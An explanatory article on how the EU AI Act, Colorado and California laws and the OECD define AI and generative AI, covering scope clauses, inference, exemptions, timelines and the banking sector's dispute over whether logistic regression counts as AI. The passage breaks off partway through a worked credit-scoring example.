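# How laws define "AI" and "generative AI", and what the definitions cover

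## What a legal definition of AI decides

A legal definition of artificial intelligence (AI) determines which software a statute, regulation or purchasing rule applies to. It forms part of the law's scope clause, which sets out the systems, people and uses the law covers and those it exempts. The best-known example is in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes the law as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide. The United States has no equivalent federal statute, but several states and New York City have passed narrower laws, and federal agencies follow White House memoranda when they buy AI.

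Some of these definitions depend on how the software works, and others on the decision it affects or the content it produces, so the same product can be subject to legal duties in one jurisdiction and none in another.

### How the software differs

The definitions rely on a few distinctions between ways of building software. A rule-based system follows only instructions that people wrote. One example is an email program that moves every message containing the word "lottery" to the junk folder. A person chose the word, and the program will keep catching "lottery" and missing "l0ttery" until someone edits the list. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give another example, a database query that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month.

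In machine learning, programmers fit a model to data instead of writing every rule by hand. For a spam filter, they collect emails that people have labelled "spam" or "not spam", and an algorithm calculates how strongly each feature of a message indicates spam. Suppose it assigns +2 to the word "prize", +1 to an unknown sender and −3 to a colleague's name, and the filter junks anything that scores above 2. A message from an unknown sender containing the word "prize" scores 3 and goes to junk. If it also names a colleague, it scores 0 and stays in the inbox. The algorithm derived these numbers from the labelled emails, and different examples would have produced different numbers.

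Generative AI produces new text, images, audio or video. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a sentence. Given "Thank you for your", it might predict "application", then the word after that, and so on until the text is complete. The European Commission points out that such content is technically a sequence of predictions, but the AI Act lists it as a separate kind of output because it is so prevalent in generative systems. A spam filter and a chatbot can therefore share much of the same technology and still fall into different legal categories.

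### The gates

Under a scope clause, a duty arises only for software that meets three conditions. The software must be an AI system, or fit whatever other central term the law uses. It must belong to a category that the law regulates, and no exemption may apply. The clause also determines whether the duty falls on the company that built the software or the one that uses it.

A system can meet the EU AI Act's definition of AI without falling under the Act's main duties. The Act defines an AI system, in short, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A spam filter that uses machine learning meets this definition, and the European Commission uses an AI-enabled spam filter to illustrate one type of machine learning. But the main duties apply to prohibited practices, high-risk AI systems (those with the heaviest duties short of a ban) and a limited number of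 systems with transparency duties, and ordinary email filtering belongs to none of these groups. The Commission expects "the vast majority of systems" to be in the same position, with no requirements to meet.

Article 4 of the Act, however, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote in July, applies to AI systems in general. Providers, who develop a system and supply it under their own name, and deployers, who use it professionally, must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. The company that sells the spam filter must therefore help its employees understand AI, but it doesn't have to change the filter. If the filter only matched a list of forbidden words, even the literacy duty would not apply, because people would have written all the rules.

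The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* excludes spam filters by name, whether or not they learned from data. Its central term is automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which it defines as technology that processes personal data and computes an output that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The definition excludes fourteen named technologies, including calculators, firewalls, spell-checking and "spam- and robocall-filtering".

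Suppose a software company trains a tool on records of past hiring to read CVs and rank job applicants, then sells it to employers. The tool is an AI system in the EU for the same reason as the spam filter, but its use also puts it in a regulated category. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises the Act's employment entry as covering systems that analyse and filter job applications, including CV screening.

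Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, but a provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before release and register the system. A tool that ranks candidates is unlikely to qualify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates among their high-risk examples, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. Under the same draft, a tool that materially influences an employment decision may be high-risk even if a human makes the final choice, according to Angene's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (2026). Finally, the software company has duties as the provider, and the employer has separate duties as the deployer.

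Colorado's definition of ADMT covers tools that rank applicants regardless of method, so it includes both a trained model and a hand-written script that awards a point for each year of experience. The next test is whether the output materially influences a consequential decision, such as one about a job, loan, home, insurance, health care or public benefit. To do so, the output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for which the statute's examples include ranking and scoring. A tool that an employee uses solely to summarise or organise applications for human review is exempt. Hospitals and insurers have wide exemptions for their main business, but these do not extend to hiring, so the law still applies to a hospital that ranks nurses' CVs.

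The software company must then give employers documentation on the tool's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. The employer must notify applicants before using the tool and, if it turns someone down, explain the tool's role in plain language within thirty days. A rejected applicant can also ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

California's rules on ADMT, which regulators wrote under the state's privacy law, cover technology only if it substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). If the recruiter knows how to interpret the ranking, analyses it along with any other relevant information and has authority to change the decision, the tool is outside the rules. The same tool can therefore be covered in Colorado but not in California. California's rules also do not apply to a business that has less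 than roughly $28 million in annual revenue, handles the personal information of fewer than 100,000 consumers or households a year, and earns no more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information.

### Scope that is too wide or too narrow

Lawyers call a scope clause over-inclusive when it covers systems that do not pose the risk the law targets, and under-inclusive when it leaves out systems that do. The same clause can be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive.

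The EU's AI Act gives high-risk status to certain AI systems that act as a safety component, meaning a part of a product intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. In the 2026 amendments, the EU conceded that the original definition of "safety component" was unclear and risked giving high-risk status to more systems than the danger justified. The new text excludes systems used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

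The AI Act's definition may be under-inclusive. It does not cover a short script that rejects every applicant with a two-year gap in employment, because a person wrote the script's only rule. Yet the script would shut out people who had stayed at home to care for a relative, just as a trained model might. Whether this is a defect depends on the Act's purpose. If the purpose is to prevent unfair rejections, the Act misses an obvious case. But its high-risk requirements address what the European Union describes as risks inherent to AI systems: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. A one-line script can be biased, but its behaviour is predictable and an inspector could read it in a few seconds. Colorado's legislators chose to regulate the decision, so their law covers the script.

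A definition that is too narrow is also harder to correct than one that is too broad. If the definition covers software needlessly, a later test can still exclude it, as happens with the spam filter in the EU. No later test can bring in software that the definition leaves out, however much harm it does. This favours a broad definition, but companies then have to check many harmless products before they can set them aside, and the burden stays small only as long as the regulated categories stay narrow.

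A company cannot always tell in advance whether the legal definition covers its product. The European Commission declined to draw up an exhaustive list of AI systems and wants each product judged on its own architecture and functionality. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

### The laws and their dates

The main laws and rules are these.

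| Law or rule | What it regulates | Central term | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | AI systems, according to risk, and general-purpose AI models | AI system | Applies in part; high-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Tools that materially influence consequential decisions | Covered ADMT | Signed 14 May 2026; starts 1 January 2027 |
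| California privacy regulations on ADMT | Tools that substantially replace human judgement in significant decisions | ADMT | Final; start 1 January 2027 |
| California AI Transparency Act (SB 942) | Disclosure of synthetic content by large generative AI services | Generative AI system | Enacted 2024; a 2025 amendment set the start at 2 August 2026 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers' use of automated tools in hiring and promotion | Automated employment decision tool | Enforcement began in July 2023 |
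| US federal procurement memoranda, chiefly M-25-22 | Federal agencies' purchases of AI | AI system | M-25-22 issued April 2025 |

The EU's dates changed in July 2026, when legislators postponed the high-risk duties. They did so largely because the technical standards that companies need were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service has kept up to date, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. The sequence now runs as follows:

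- 2 February 2025: the definition of an AI system and the original bans begin to apply.
- 2 August 2026: most of the remaining rules apply, including the transparency duties in Article 50.
- 2 December 2026: providers of generative systems that were on the market before 2 August must now mark their output as artificial. New bans also start, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material.
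- 2 December 2027: duties begin for listed high-risk uses, such as CV screening.
- 2 August 2028: duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products.

If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, the European Union lets it keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A CV-ranking tool that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years. For systems intended for use by public authorities, this concession ends on 2 August 2030.

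Colorado's law may start later than the table shows. It replaces a 2024 statute on high-risk AI systems that never took effect. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the 2024 statute on 27 April 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a pending lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, might delay the replacement too. The state's Department of Law kept the January date in its draft rules of October 2026. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the final rules would appear only shortly before companies had to obey them, and asked for a grace period of at least twelve months.

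No federal measure had displaced the state laws by the end of November 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main attempts were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, none of which is a statute. H.R. 9925, a bill before Congress, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, but would preserve state rules for deployers and state procurement.

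## The case for one broad definition based on inference

Supporters of a broad definition want the law to define AI by what it does and to specify in later clauses who has duties. Programmers change their methods faster than legislators can amend a statute, so a law that names today's techniques may not cover the next one. Supporters also argue that a broad definition costs companies little, as long as the law imposes no duties for most of the systems it covers.

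The Brussels think tank CEPS calls a broad definition key to the AI Act's success, and would let the EU's AI Office adapt the Act to particular sectors and uses. In *The Challenge of Defining AI in the EU AI Act*, Boone (2025) asks for a clear definition that leaves room for future technology, concentrates on systems that make predictions, recommendations and decisions, and can be changed only through the EU's legislative process. *AB 2885* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill to define AI in state law, outlines a similar plan in which the state would adopt "a single, broad definition" and each later bill would cite it and add language to narrow its own scope.

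When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it considered and rejected mandatory requirements for all AI systems regardless of risk. It preferred binding requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. As a result, according to paragraph 63 of the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition, most AI systems face no requirements under the Act, leaving aside the staff-literacy duty in Article 4.

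### Function or resemblance to people

Legislators could instead define AI by comparing it with human beings, as early policy documents often did. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) examined 40 English-language documents published by governments, companies and non-profit groups between 2017 and 2019. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it. In the rest, 57% of the definitions emphasised a comparison with human thought or behaviour.

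AI researchers leaned the other way. In the first of two surveys, 18 of the 98 researchers wrote their own definition, and 72% of those definitions described AI by how well a system reasons or achieves its goals. That is a small sample, and the two people who sorted the answers into types initially agreed on only 56% of them. The second survey gives firmer evidence. It offered 86 researchers four definitions, two of which made no comparison with people, and 65% preferred one of those two.

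The choice of definition affects which products a law covers. When Krafft and colleagues asked researchers about particular technologies without defining AI, 80% agreed that automated licence-plate readers are AI. Earlier research on city technology policy had found that government employees did not classify them as AI. A law that defines AI by its likeness to humans could easily exclude these readers, because they do not seem much like people.

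Such a law might also lose coverage over time, as people get used to the technology. Krafft and colleagues quote John McCarthy, a founder of the field, as saying, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." They also argue that human-like definitions suit hypothetical future systems better than existing ones. Chatbots have since weakened that argument, but it still holds for the plate reader.

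Only 60% of the researchers called the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, an AI technology. A definition based on function therefore still has to distinguish simple software from AI.

### How the wording changed

Krafft and colleagues recommended the definition that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in May 2019 as part of its AI Principles. It described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings, for objectives set by humans. It did not mention inference. Read literally, it would cover even the one-line script that rejects job applicants with a two-year gap in employment, because a machine runs the script, an employer sets the objective, and the output is a decision.

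In April 2021, the European Commission instead proposed to define AI by listing techniques in an annex. In a public consultation the year before, which drew 1,215 contributions, stakeholders had mostly asked for a narrow, clear and precise definition. The proposed Article 3(1), reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), covered software built with "one or more of the techniques and approaches" in the annex. The Commission wanted the definition to be "as technology neutral and future proof as possible", and planned to update the annex on its own as technology changed. Software built only with unlisted techniques would fall outside the Act until the Commission added them. Boone's condition that only legislators should change the definition would rule out this arrangement.

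The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, narrowed the text in late 2022. It aimed to separate AI more clearly from "more classical software systems", according to its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The Council deleted the annex and the Commission's power to rewrite it. An AI system now had to operate with "elements of autonomy" and infer how to achieve its objectives through machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, or both, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022). An earlier Council draft had required "a certain level" of autonomy. The drafters changed the phrase for clarity and precision, though neither version specifies how much autonomy is required. BusinessEurope, an employers' lobby, praised the more focused definition.

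Chancel, in a commentary on the Act, notes that negotiators deleted a reference to statistical approaches. Statistics no longer had its own category, but the Council narrowed the definition less than this suggests. Its explanation of machine learning still included many statistical methods, such as logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome like whether a borrower will repay a loan. It also listed Bayesian estimation and "search and optimisation methods".

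In 2023 the OECD revised its definition, partly to encourage alignment with rules under discussion in the EU and Japan. The new text covers a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A system's objectives no longer have to be "human-defined" but may be explicit or implicit, because a language model acquires some of its objectives from imitating human text and from human feedback. The OECD also added "content", a word already in the Commission's 2021 draft, to the examples of outputs to make clear that the definition includes generative AI.

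EU legislators then adopted most of the OECD's wording in the final Article 3(1). They moved the techniques into recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, which guide interpretation but cannot create duties on their own. Schoenherr's *AI-Act Draft Status 21 January 2024* (2024) contains a near-final version of the recital, then numbered 6. This version describes the capability to infer as a key characteristic of AI systems and lists machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that enable it. According to this version, inference goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling". The recital also excludes systems that rely on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

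The final text still lists techniques, but the list moved from an annex to the definition itself and then to a recital, and it became less rigid. Under the Council's version, a system that used neither of the two named approaches could not be AI. Recital 12 says only that the techniques "include" these two, so a court could accept a new method that neither learns from data nor reasons from encoded knowledge.

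The definition has lasted so far. The EU amended much of the Act in July 2026, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text, shows no change to Article 3(1). The definition also covers the chatbots that appeared during the negotiations. This is only weak evidence for a broad definition, because the Council's narrower text would also have covered chatbots, which rely on machine learning.

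### The seven elements

The European Commission divides Article 3(1) into seven elements, and six of them exclude very little.

First, the system must be "machine-based", meaning it needs hardware and software to compute. The Commission includes quantum computers, and even biological systems if they provide computational capacity.

Second, developers must have designed the system to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". The Commission treats autonomy as a necessary condition, but this condition excludes only systems that work solely under full manual control. A system meets it even if a person types in every input, as long as the system generates an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly. By that standard, even a pocket calculator appears to have some autonomy, since the person who enters 17 × 23 does not specify the answer, 391.

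The third element, adaptiveness, means that a system keeps learning after its release, so the same input may later produce a different result. This ability is optional, since under the Act a system "may" have it. A spam filter can therefore be an AI system whether it keeps learning from its users' corrections or the manufacturer froze it before sale.

The system must also have objectives, which can be explicit, such as a cost function that the developer programs it to minimise, or implicit in its training data or behaviour. It is hard to think of useful software that has none. The Commission distinguishes these objectives from the system's intended purpose. A company's virtual assistant might have the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately, while its purpose is to help one department with its work. The definition refers only to objectives, but the intended purpose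 helps determine whether a system is high-risk under the Act.

Two more elements concern the system's outputs. The first lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, but the words "such as" mean that other outputs can also count. The second requires that the outputs be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. A robot arm that moves an object meets this condition, and so does software that changes a flow of data. A payroll program that sends each month's salary figures to the bank would satisfy both elements.

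The remaining test is inference, which the Commission calls a "key, indispensable condition" for distinguishing AI from other software. The calculator and the payroll program meet most of the other tests, but they fall outside the Act because people wrote all their rules.

### Inference while building a system and while using it

Engineers usually use "inference" to mean a finished model processing a new input. The OECD explains the word the same way, with the example of an object-recognition system that passes the pixels of an image through a neural network to identify what the image shows. If inference meant only this, the test would exclude few programs. Payroll software also takes an input, the hours someone worked, and passes it through formulas to produce an output.

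The European Commission therefore reads the phrase "infers how to generate outputs" more broadly, to include how the system was built. It divides a system's life into a building phase before deployment and a use phase afterwards. In the building phase, developers apply AI techniques that derive a model or algorithm from data or encoded knowledge. In the use phase, the system applies that model or algorithm to new inputs. The definition's seven elements do not all have to be present in both phases, so a system that stopped learning at release can still qualify.

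In the spam filter from the previous section, an algorithm calculated the scores from labelled emails. Suppose that a programmer at another company chooses the same scores by judgement and types them in. The two filters would sort every message identically, but on the Commission's general account of inference only the first is an AI system, because its scores came from data rather than from a person. An inspector, or a customer who wanted to know whether the Act applied, could not tell this from the finished code and would have to ask how each company had arrived at its scores.

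This problem mostly concerns small models. A large language model contains billions of numbers, too many for anyone to choose by judgement, so its size alone shows that it learned them.

Logic- and knowledge-based approaches are harder to fit into the two phases. Experts write down facts and rules, and a program called an inference engine combines them to reach conclusions. The Commission's examples include early expert systems for medical diagnosis. Suppose doctors enter two rules: fever with a stiff neck suggests meningitis, and suspected meningitis requires urgent referral. If a patient has both symptoms, the engine recommends urgent referral, which it could not do from either rule alone. The system counts as AI even though people wrote both rules and the reasoning takes place during use.

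A programmer could write the same two rules as consecutive "if" statements in a script without changing the advice any patient gets. The script would probably fall outside the Act under the exclusion for rules written solely by people. In this case, the legal difference depends on whether the software has a separate engine for combining rules.

### California's version

California adopted a definition close to the OECD's in 2024. Legislators had introduced 63 bills and resolutions containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the 2023–2024 session, compared with 13 in 2021–2022. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 12 bills with their own definitions and 25 that used the term without defining it. Of those 12, SB 970 defined AI as a simulation of human intelligence, and AB 1873 covered only systems that make "a virtual output", so it would have been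 unclear whether a robot arm was covered.

According to *California Legislative Session Roundup* (Williams, 2024), AB 2885 supplied a common definition, which took effect on 1 January 2025. The definition differs from the international texts in several details.

| Part of the definition | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | California AB 2885, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | Machine-based | Machine-based | Machine-based | Engineered or machine-based |
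| Objectives | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| Inference | Not mentioned | Infers | Infers | Can infer |
| Outputs named | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus content | The same, plus content | None |
| Environment | Real or virtual | Physical or virtual | Physical or virtual | Physical or virtual |
| Autonomy | Varying levels | Differs between systems | Varying levels | "Varies in its level" |
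| Adaptiveness | Not mentioned | Differs between systems | Optional | Not mentioned |

Most of these differences have little effect. California added "engineered or" because future AI might run on something other than conventional machines, and the committee mentioned research that uses biological matter instead of silicon. The European Commission reaches the same result by interpreting "machine-based" to include biological computing. California leaves out adaptiveness, which changes nothing because the EU makes it optional. It also leaves out the list of outputs, but this matters little because the EU's list consists of examples.

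The wording on autonomy is more awkward. The OECD rewrote its 2019 sentence because readers might think a single system's autonomy had to change over time, when the drafters meant that some systems are more autonomous than others. The EU kept the older wording. California's phrase, a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", is even easier to misread this way. Taken literally, it would exclude a system whose autonomy never changes, but a court is unlikely to accept that reading because it would remove many ordinary AI products from the law.

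A larger difference is in what "infer" means. The California definition has no equivalent of recital 12, so it doesn't mention knowledge-based systems or expressly exclude rules that people wrote. In explaining inference, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that an algorithm is trained on data to develop a model, which then turns inputs into outputs. If a court adopted that explanation, the medical expert system might not be AI in California because it learned nothing from data, although it would be AI in the EU. However, the committee's analysis is not part of the statute, and "infer" could also describe the expert system's reasoning.

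California has since used the definition as its supporters intended. The state's AI Transparency Act repeats it word for word and then narrows the scope. As Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.1* shows, a "covered provider" must have produced a publicly accessible generative AI system with more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users. A small developer's system can therefore meet the definition of AI without making the developer a covered provider. A 2025 statute on legal defences, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025), uses the same definition. A court's interpretation of "infer" in one of these laws could influence how lawyers read the others.

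### How clear a test inference provides

Trincado Castán (2024) points out in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* that laws need precise definitions, but there is no broad consensus on what AI is. The inference test is still easy to apply to many products. A language model qualifies because it learned from data, while a program that adds up invoices by fixed rules does not. The test is harder to apply to elaborate rule systems and simple statistical models.

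The European Commission's guidelines show the first difficulty in their treatment of rule systems. They list sorting, searching and matching among the operations through which a knowledge-based AI system can reason, but they exclude ordinary database software that sorts or filters records, which they class as basic data processing. Since the operations overlap, the difference must lie in the expert knowledge to which the software applies them. The guidelines do not explain how much knowledge is enough.

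The Commission goes beyond the words of the Act when it excludes some statistical models. It accepts that these systems can infer "in a narrow manner", but excludes them because they have little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously. Article 3(1) has no such threshold. It is also odd to exclude systems for weakness in this ability when the Commission set a low bar for autonomy and treated the similar ability to adapt as optional. Logistic regression is an example of the resulting uncertainty. The Council listed it under machine learning in 2022, but the Commission named it in 2025 when describing software outside the definition.

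*A closer look at the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the IT company Conclusion, warns that providers might try to avoid the Act by claiming that their models are too simple to count as AI. Their incentive to do so depends on how customers will use the software. The maker of a simple spam filter would gain almost nothing, because it would escape only the literacy duty, but the maker of a simple tool for ranking job applicants could avoid the full set of high-risk duties. The Act's risk categories can correct for a definition that covers too much, but they don't help with an unclear boundary, because a company has to know whether its product is an AI system before the categories apply.

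Patrick Grady of the Center for Data Innovation also objects to treating AI separately at all. In ITIF's *AI Act Should Be Tech Neutral to Avoid Slowing Innovation* (2023), a statement about the Commission's proposal, he argues that the law violates the principle of technology neutrality. The Center warned in its report that a broad definition would penalise technologies with no novel risks, and urged the EU to treat processes equally whether or not they use AI. The Commission had also promised technology neutrality, but by this it meant a definition that could accommodate different and future AI techniques.

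Paragraph 63 largely answers this objection for spam filters, which are subject to almost no requirements whether or not they use AI, but not for hiring tools. A hiring tool that learned its weights from past applications may have to meet the high-risk requirements, while a tool with the same weights picked by hand does not.

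## The case for leaving out established statistics and ordinary software

Banks and insurers want the definition of AI to exclude the statistical models they have used for decades. Their main concern is logistic regression, which many lenders use to estimate how likely a borrower is to default. The AI Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use. If logistic regression counts as AI, a lender that builds a new score with it must meet the high-risk requirements from December 2027; otherwise the lender has no obligations under the Act. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the law blog Data Protection Report.

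Lenders focus on the definition because they have few other ways to avoid high-risk classification. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, but never those that profile people, as DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) explains. It is hard to argue that scoring someone's ability to repay a loan isn't profiling.

### The industry's argument

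The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), a position paper on behalf of about 2,500 German financial companies, makes the most detailed case. The committee first argues that people understand established statistical models well. In a logistic regression, each input has one coefficient, a number for how strongly it raises or lowers the result. An auditor can read the coefficients and recalculate any score by hand. Analysts also choose the data and the form of the model, so the committee sees much less risk of unexpected behaviour than in a neural network.

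Banks and their supervisors already check such models. The committee lists independent reviews, documented assumptions, controls on changes, and back-testing, which compares a model's earlier predictions with what borrowers later did. Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, makes a similar point for the Actuarial Association of Europe, which wants the Commission to accept actuaries' approval of a model under Solvency II, the EU's insurance rules, as human oversight.

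The German Banking Industry Committee argues that if the AI Act applied too, companies would have to document and validate the same models under two sets of rules. Supervisors would also spend time on familiar formulas instead of on riskier systems.

The argument fits the Act's purpose fairly well. The high-risk requirements address opacity and unpredictable behaviour, and a fixed formula with a few inputs has neither problem. The argument is less convincing on bias. In its draft guidelines on high-risk AI, the European Commission gives discrimination as a particular reason for listing credit scoring, yet none of the controls the German committee names tests for discrimination. A model could predict defaults accurately, pass every back-test and still disadvantage an ethnic group because one of its inputs is the applicant's postcode. Visible coefficients would make this easier to find, but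 only if someone checked for it.

Other arguments distinguish regression from AI less clearly. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, calls logistic regression a rule-based model and stresses that it is deterministic and does not evolve after deployment. But its coefficients are calculated from data rather than set by a person's rules. A neural network can also be deterministic, and the Act covers systems that stop learning before release. The IIF (2024), a global association of financial companies, objected to covering methods that firms have "safely used for decades", but that argument is about the methods' record rather than how they work.

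The industry also disagrees about how much to exclude. AFME's *Stakeholder Consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), a response from a lobby for large banks, concentrates on "static" logistic regression, with variables that people selected. Hadjistyllis lists four kinds of actuarial method:

- Generalised linear models are a family that includes logistic regression.
- Generalised additive models replace the straight-line effect of an input with a curve.
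- Cox models estimate how factors such as smoking change the rate at which people die or fall ill.
- Mortality tables give the probability of death at each age.

A printed mortality table is very different from AI, but an additive model gets the shape of its curves from data, much as a machine-learning model does. The German committee goes further and asks to exclude the classical expert systems that health insurers use, although the Commission's guidelines count expert systems as a form of AI.

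### The four exclusions

In its guidelines on the definition, C(2025) 5053, the European Commission sets out four exclusions in paragraphs 40 to 51.

The first exclusion covers systems that improve mathematical optimisation, the search for the best solution to a problem, such as the shortest delivery route. These systems can use machine learning and still be excluded, provided it only speeds up or approximates an established calculation. The Commission's example is weather forecasting. A forecasting program solves equations for the movement of air, but clouds and turbulence take too long to calculate in full, so a learned model estimates their effects and the program feeds the estimates into the equations.

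The Commission's other example is a satellite network in which a learned model predicts traffic and helps to distribute power and bandwidth. It is less clear why this system falls outside the definition, because the same guidelines describe a system that predicts energy consumption from smart meters and weather forecasts as AI. Both systems learn from past data to predict demand. The Commission notes that the satellite system performs about as well as established methods, while the energy system finds complex correlations, but the Act does not make that distinction.

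The second exclusion, basic data processing, is the least controversial. It covers software that follows fixed instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage, such as an ordinary spreadsheet. It also covers software that only describes data, such as a dashboard of total sales, regional averages and trends, or a program that checks whether a survey result is statistically significant. The Commission notes that the dashboard does not recommend which products to promote. If the manufacturer added recommendations based on patterns in past sales, the exclusion would probably no longer apply.

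Third, the Commission excludes classical heuristics, which are practical methods for finding a good answer when an exact one would take too long. Its example is a chess program that uses the minimax algorithm and has not been trained on past games. The program works through sequences of its own moves and the opponent's replies, up to some limit. It scores each resulting position by a formula, for instance nine points for a queen and one for a pawn, and picks the move that leaves it best off against the strongest replies.

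But the lack of training cannot explain why the chess program falls outside the definition, because the Commission also counts knowledge-based systems as AI, and they need not learn from data either. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among these systems, and minimax is a search method. The program's piece values are also a simple form of expert knowledge. Data Protection Report finds it unclear why heuristics should be excluded for being rule-based when the Commission includes other rule-based approaches.

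The fourth exclusion is for simple prediction. A program that uses the past week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast is not an AI system. The European Commission also excludes a program that always predicts the historical average of a share price, and one that estimates how long a customer's complaint will take from the average of earlier complaints. Analysts often use such averages as a baseline to judge whether a more advanced model is worth having.

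### Age and performance as tests

Within these exclusions, the Commission uses two tests that are not in the Act. Under paragraph 42, the fact that a system "has been used in consolidated manner for many years" may indicate basic data processing. Paragraph 49 excludes any system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if it technically uses machine learning.

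Considering a method's age makes some sense. Data Protection Report suggests that the Act may be aimed at new technologies whose risks people do not yet fully understand. Logistic regression has been used for decades, so statisticians know where it fails. But a lender can apply an old method to new data for a new purpose, and the method's long record is then little help in predicting how the new model will treat applicants. Age also fits the Commission's own examples badly, since early expert systems for medical diagnosis are decades old and still count as AI. The Commission calls long use only an indication and does not specify how many years are enough.

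Under the performance test, a system could even become AI without any change to its code. Suppose a supermarket trains a neural network to predict its daily milk sales, and the network is no more accurate than last month's average. Read literally, paragraph 49 takes the network outside the definition. If sales then become more erratic and the network predicts them better than the average does, it becomes an AI system. The supermarket would also need to know which measure of accuracy to use and how large an improvement counts, which the guidelines don't specify.

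A narrower reading of the fourth exclusion avoids most of this problem. The Commission's examples are averages and what it calls trivial predictors, so it may have meant to exclude only systems that use such a rule themselves. In that case the exclusion is sensible but covers little, and not credit scores, which weigh several facts about a person.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, rejects both tests. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), it calls the first "bizarre" and argues that how long a system has been in use should be irrelevant.

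### The dispute over logistic regression

The Commission knew that logistic regression was a problem before it wrote the guidelines. In its consultation questionnaire, which AFME answered, it named the method as one that had raised questions about where the definition ends. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act* that the Commission told member states' representatives in December 2024 that it considered regression techniques to be AI. Banks had been trying to get these techniques excluded since negotiations over the Act began.

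The Commission's departments then disagreed about whether the Act should cover logistic regression. *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 5 February that the dispute had delayed the guidelines. The first version of the guidelines, C(2025) 924, is dated the next day.

Paragraph 42 of that version excluded systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that accelerate and approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The financial industry took this to mean that regression itself was outside the Act. Leaseurope says it and other financial lobbies helped move the Commission towards a narrower definition. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties replied on 7 February that the paragraph excluded regression only as an aid to optimisation, and that a regression model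 used to help make decisions about people was still AI.

The European Commission formally adopted the guidelines on 29 July 2025 as C(2025) 5053. It kept the sentence on regression, which left both sides' questions unanswered.

### A credit score with three inputs

Suppose a bank has records of 50,000 past loans, each marked "repaid" or "defaulted". Its analysts choose three inputs: the borrower's yearly income in thousands of euros, the share of that income that goes on existing debts, and the number of payments the borrower missed in the past two years. An algorithm then finds the coefficients under which the actual pattern of repayments and defaults would have been most likely. With invented numbers, the result might be:

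z = −2.5 − 0.03 × income + 4 × debt share + 0.8 × missed payments

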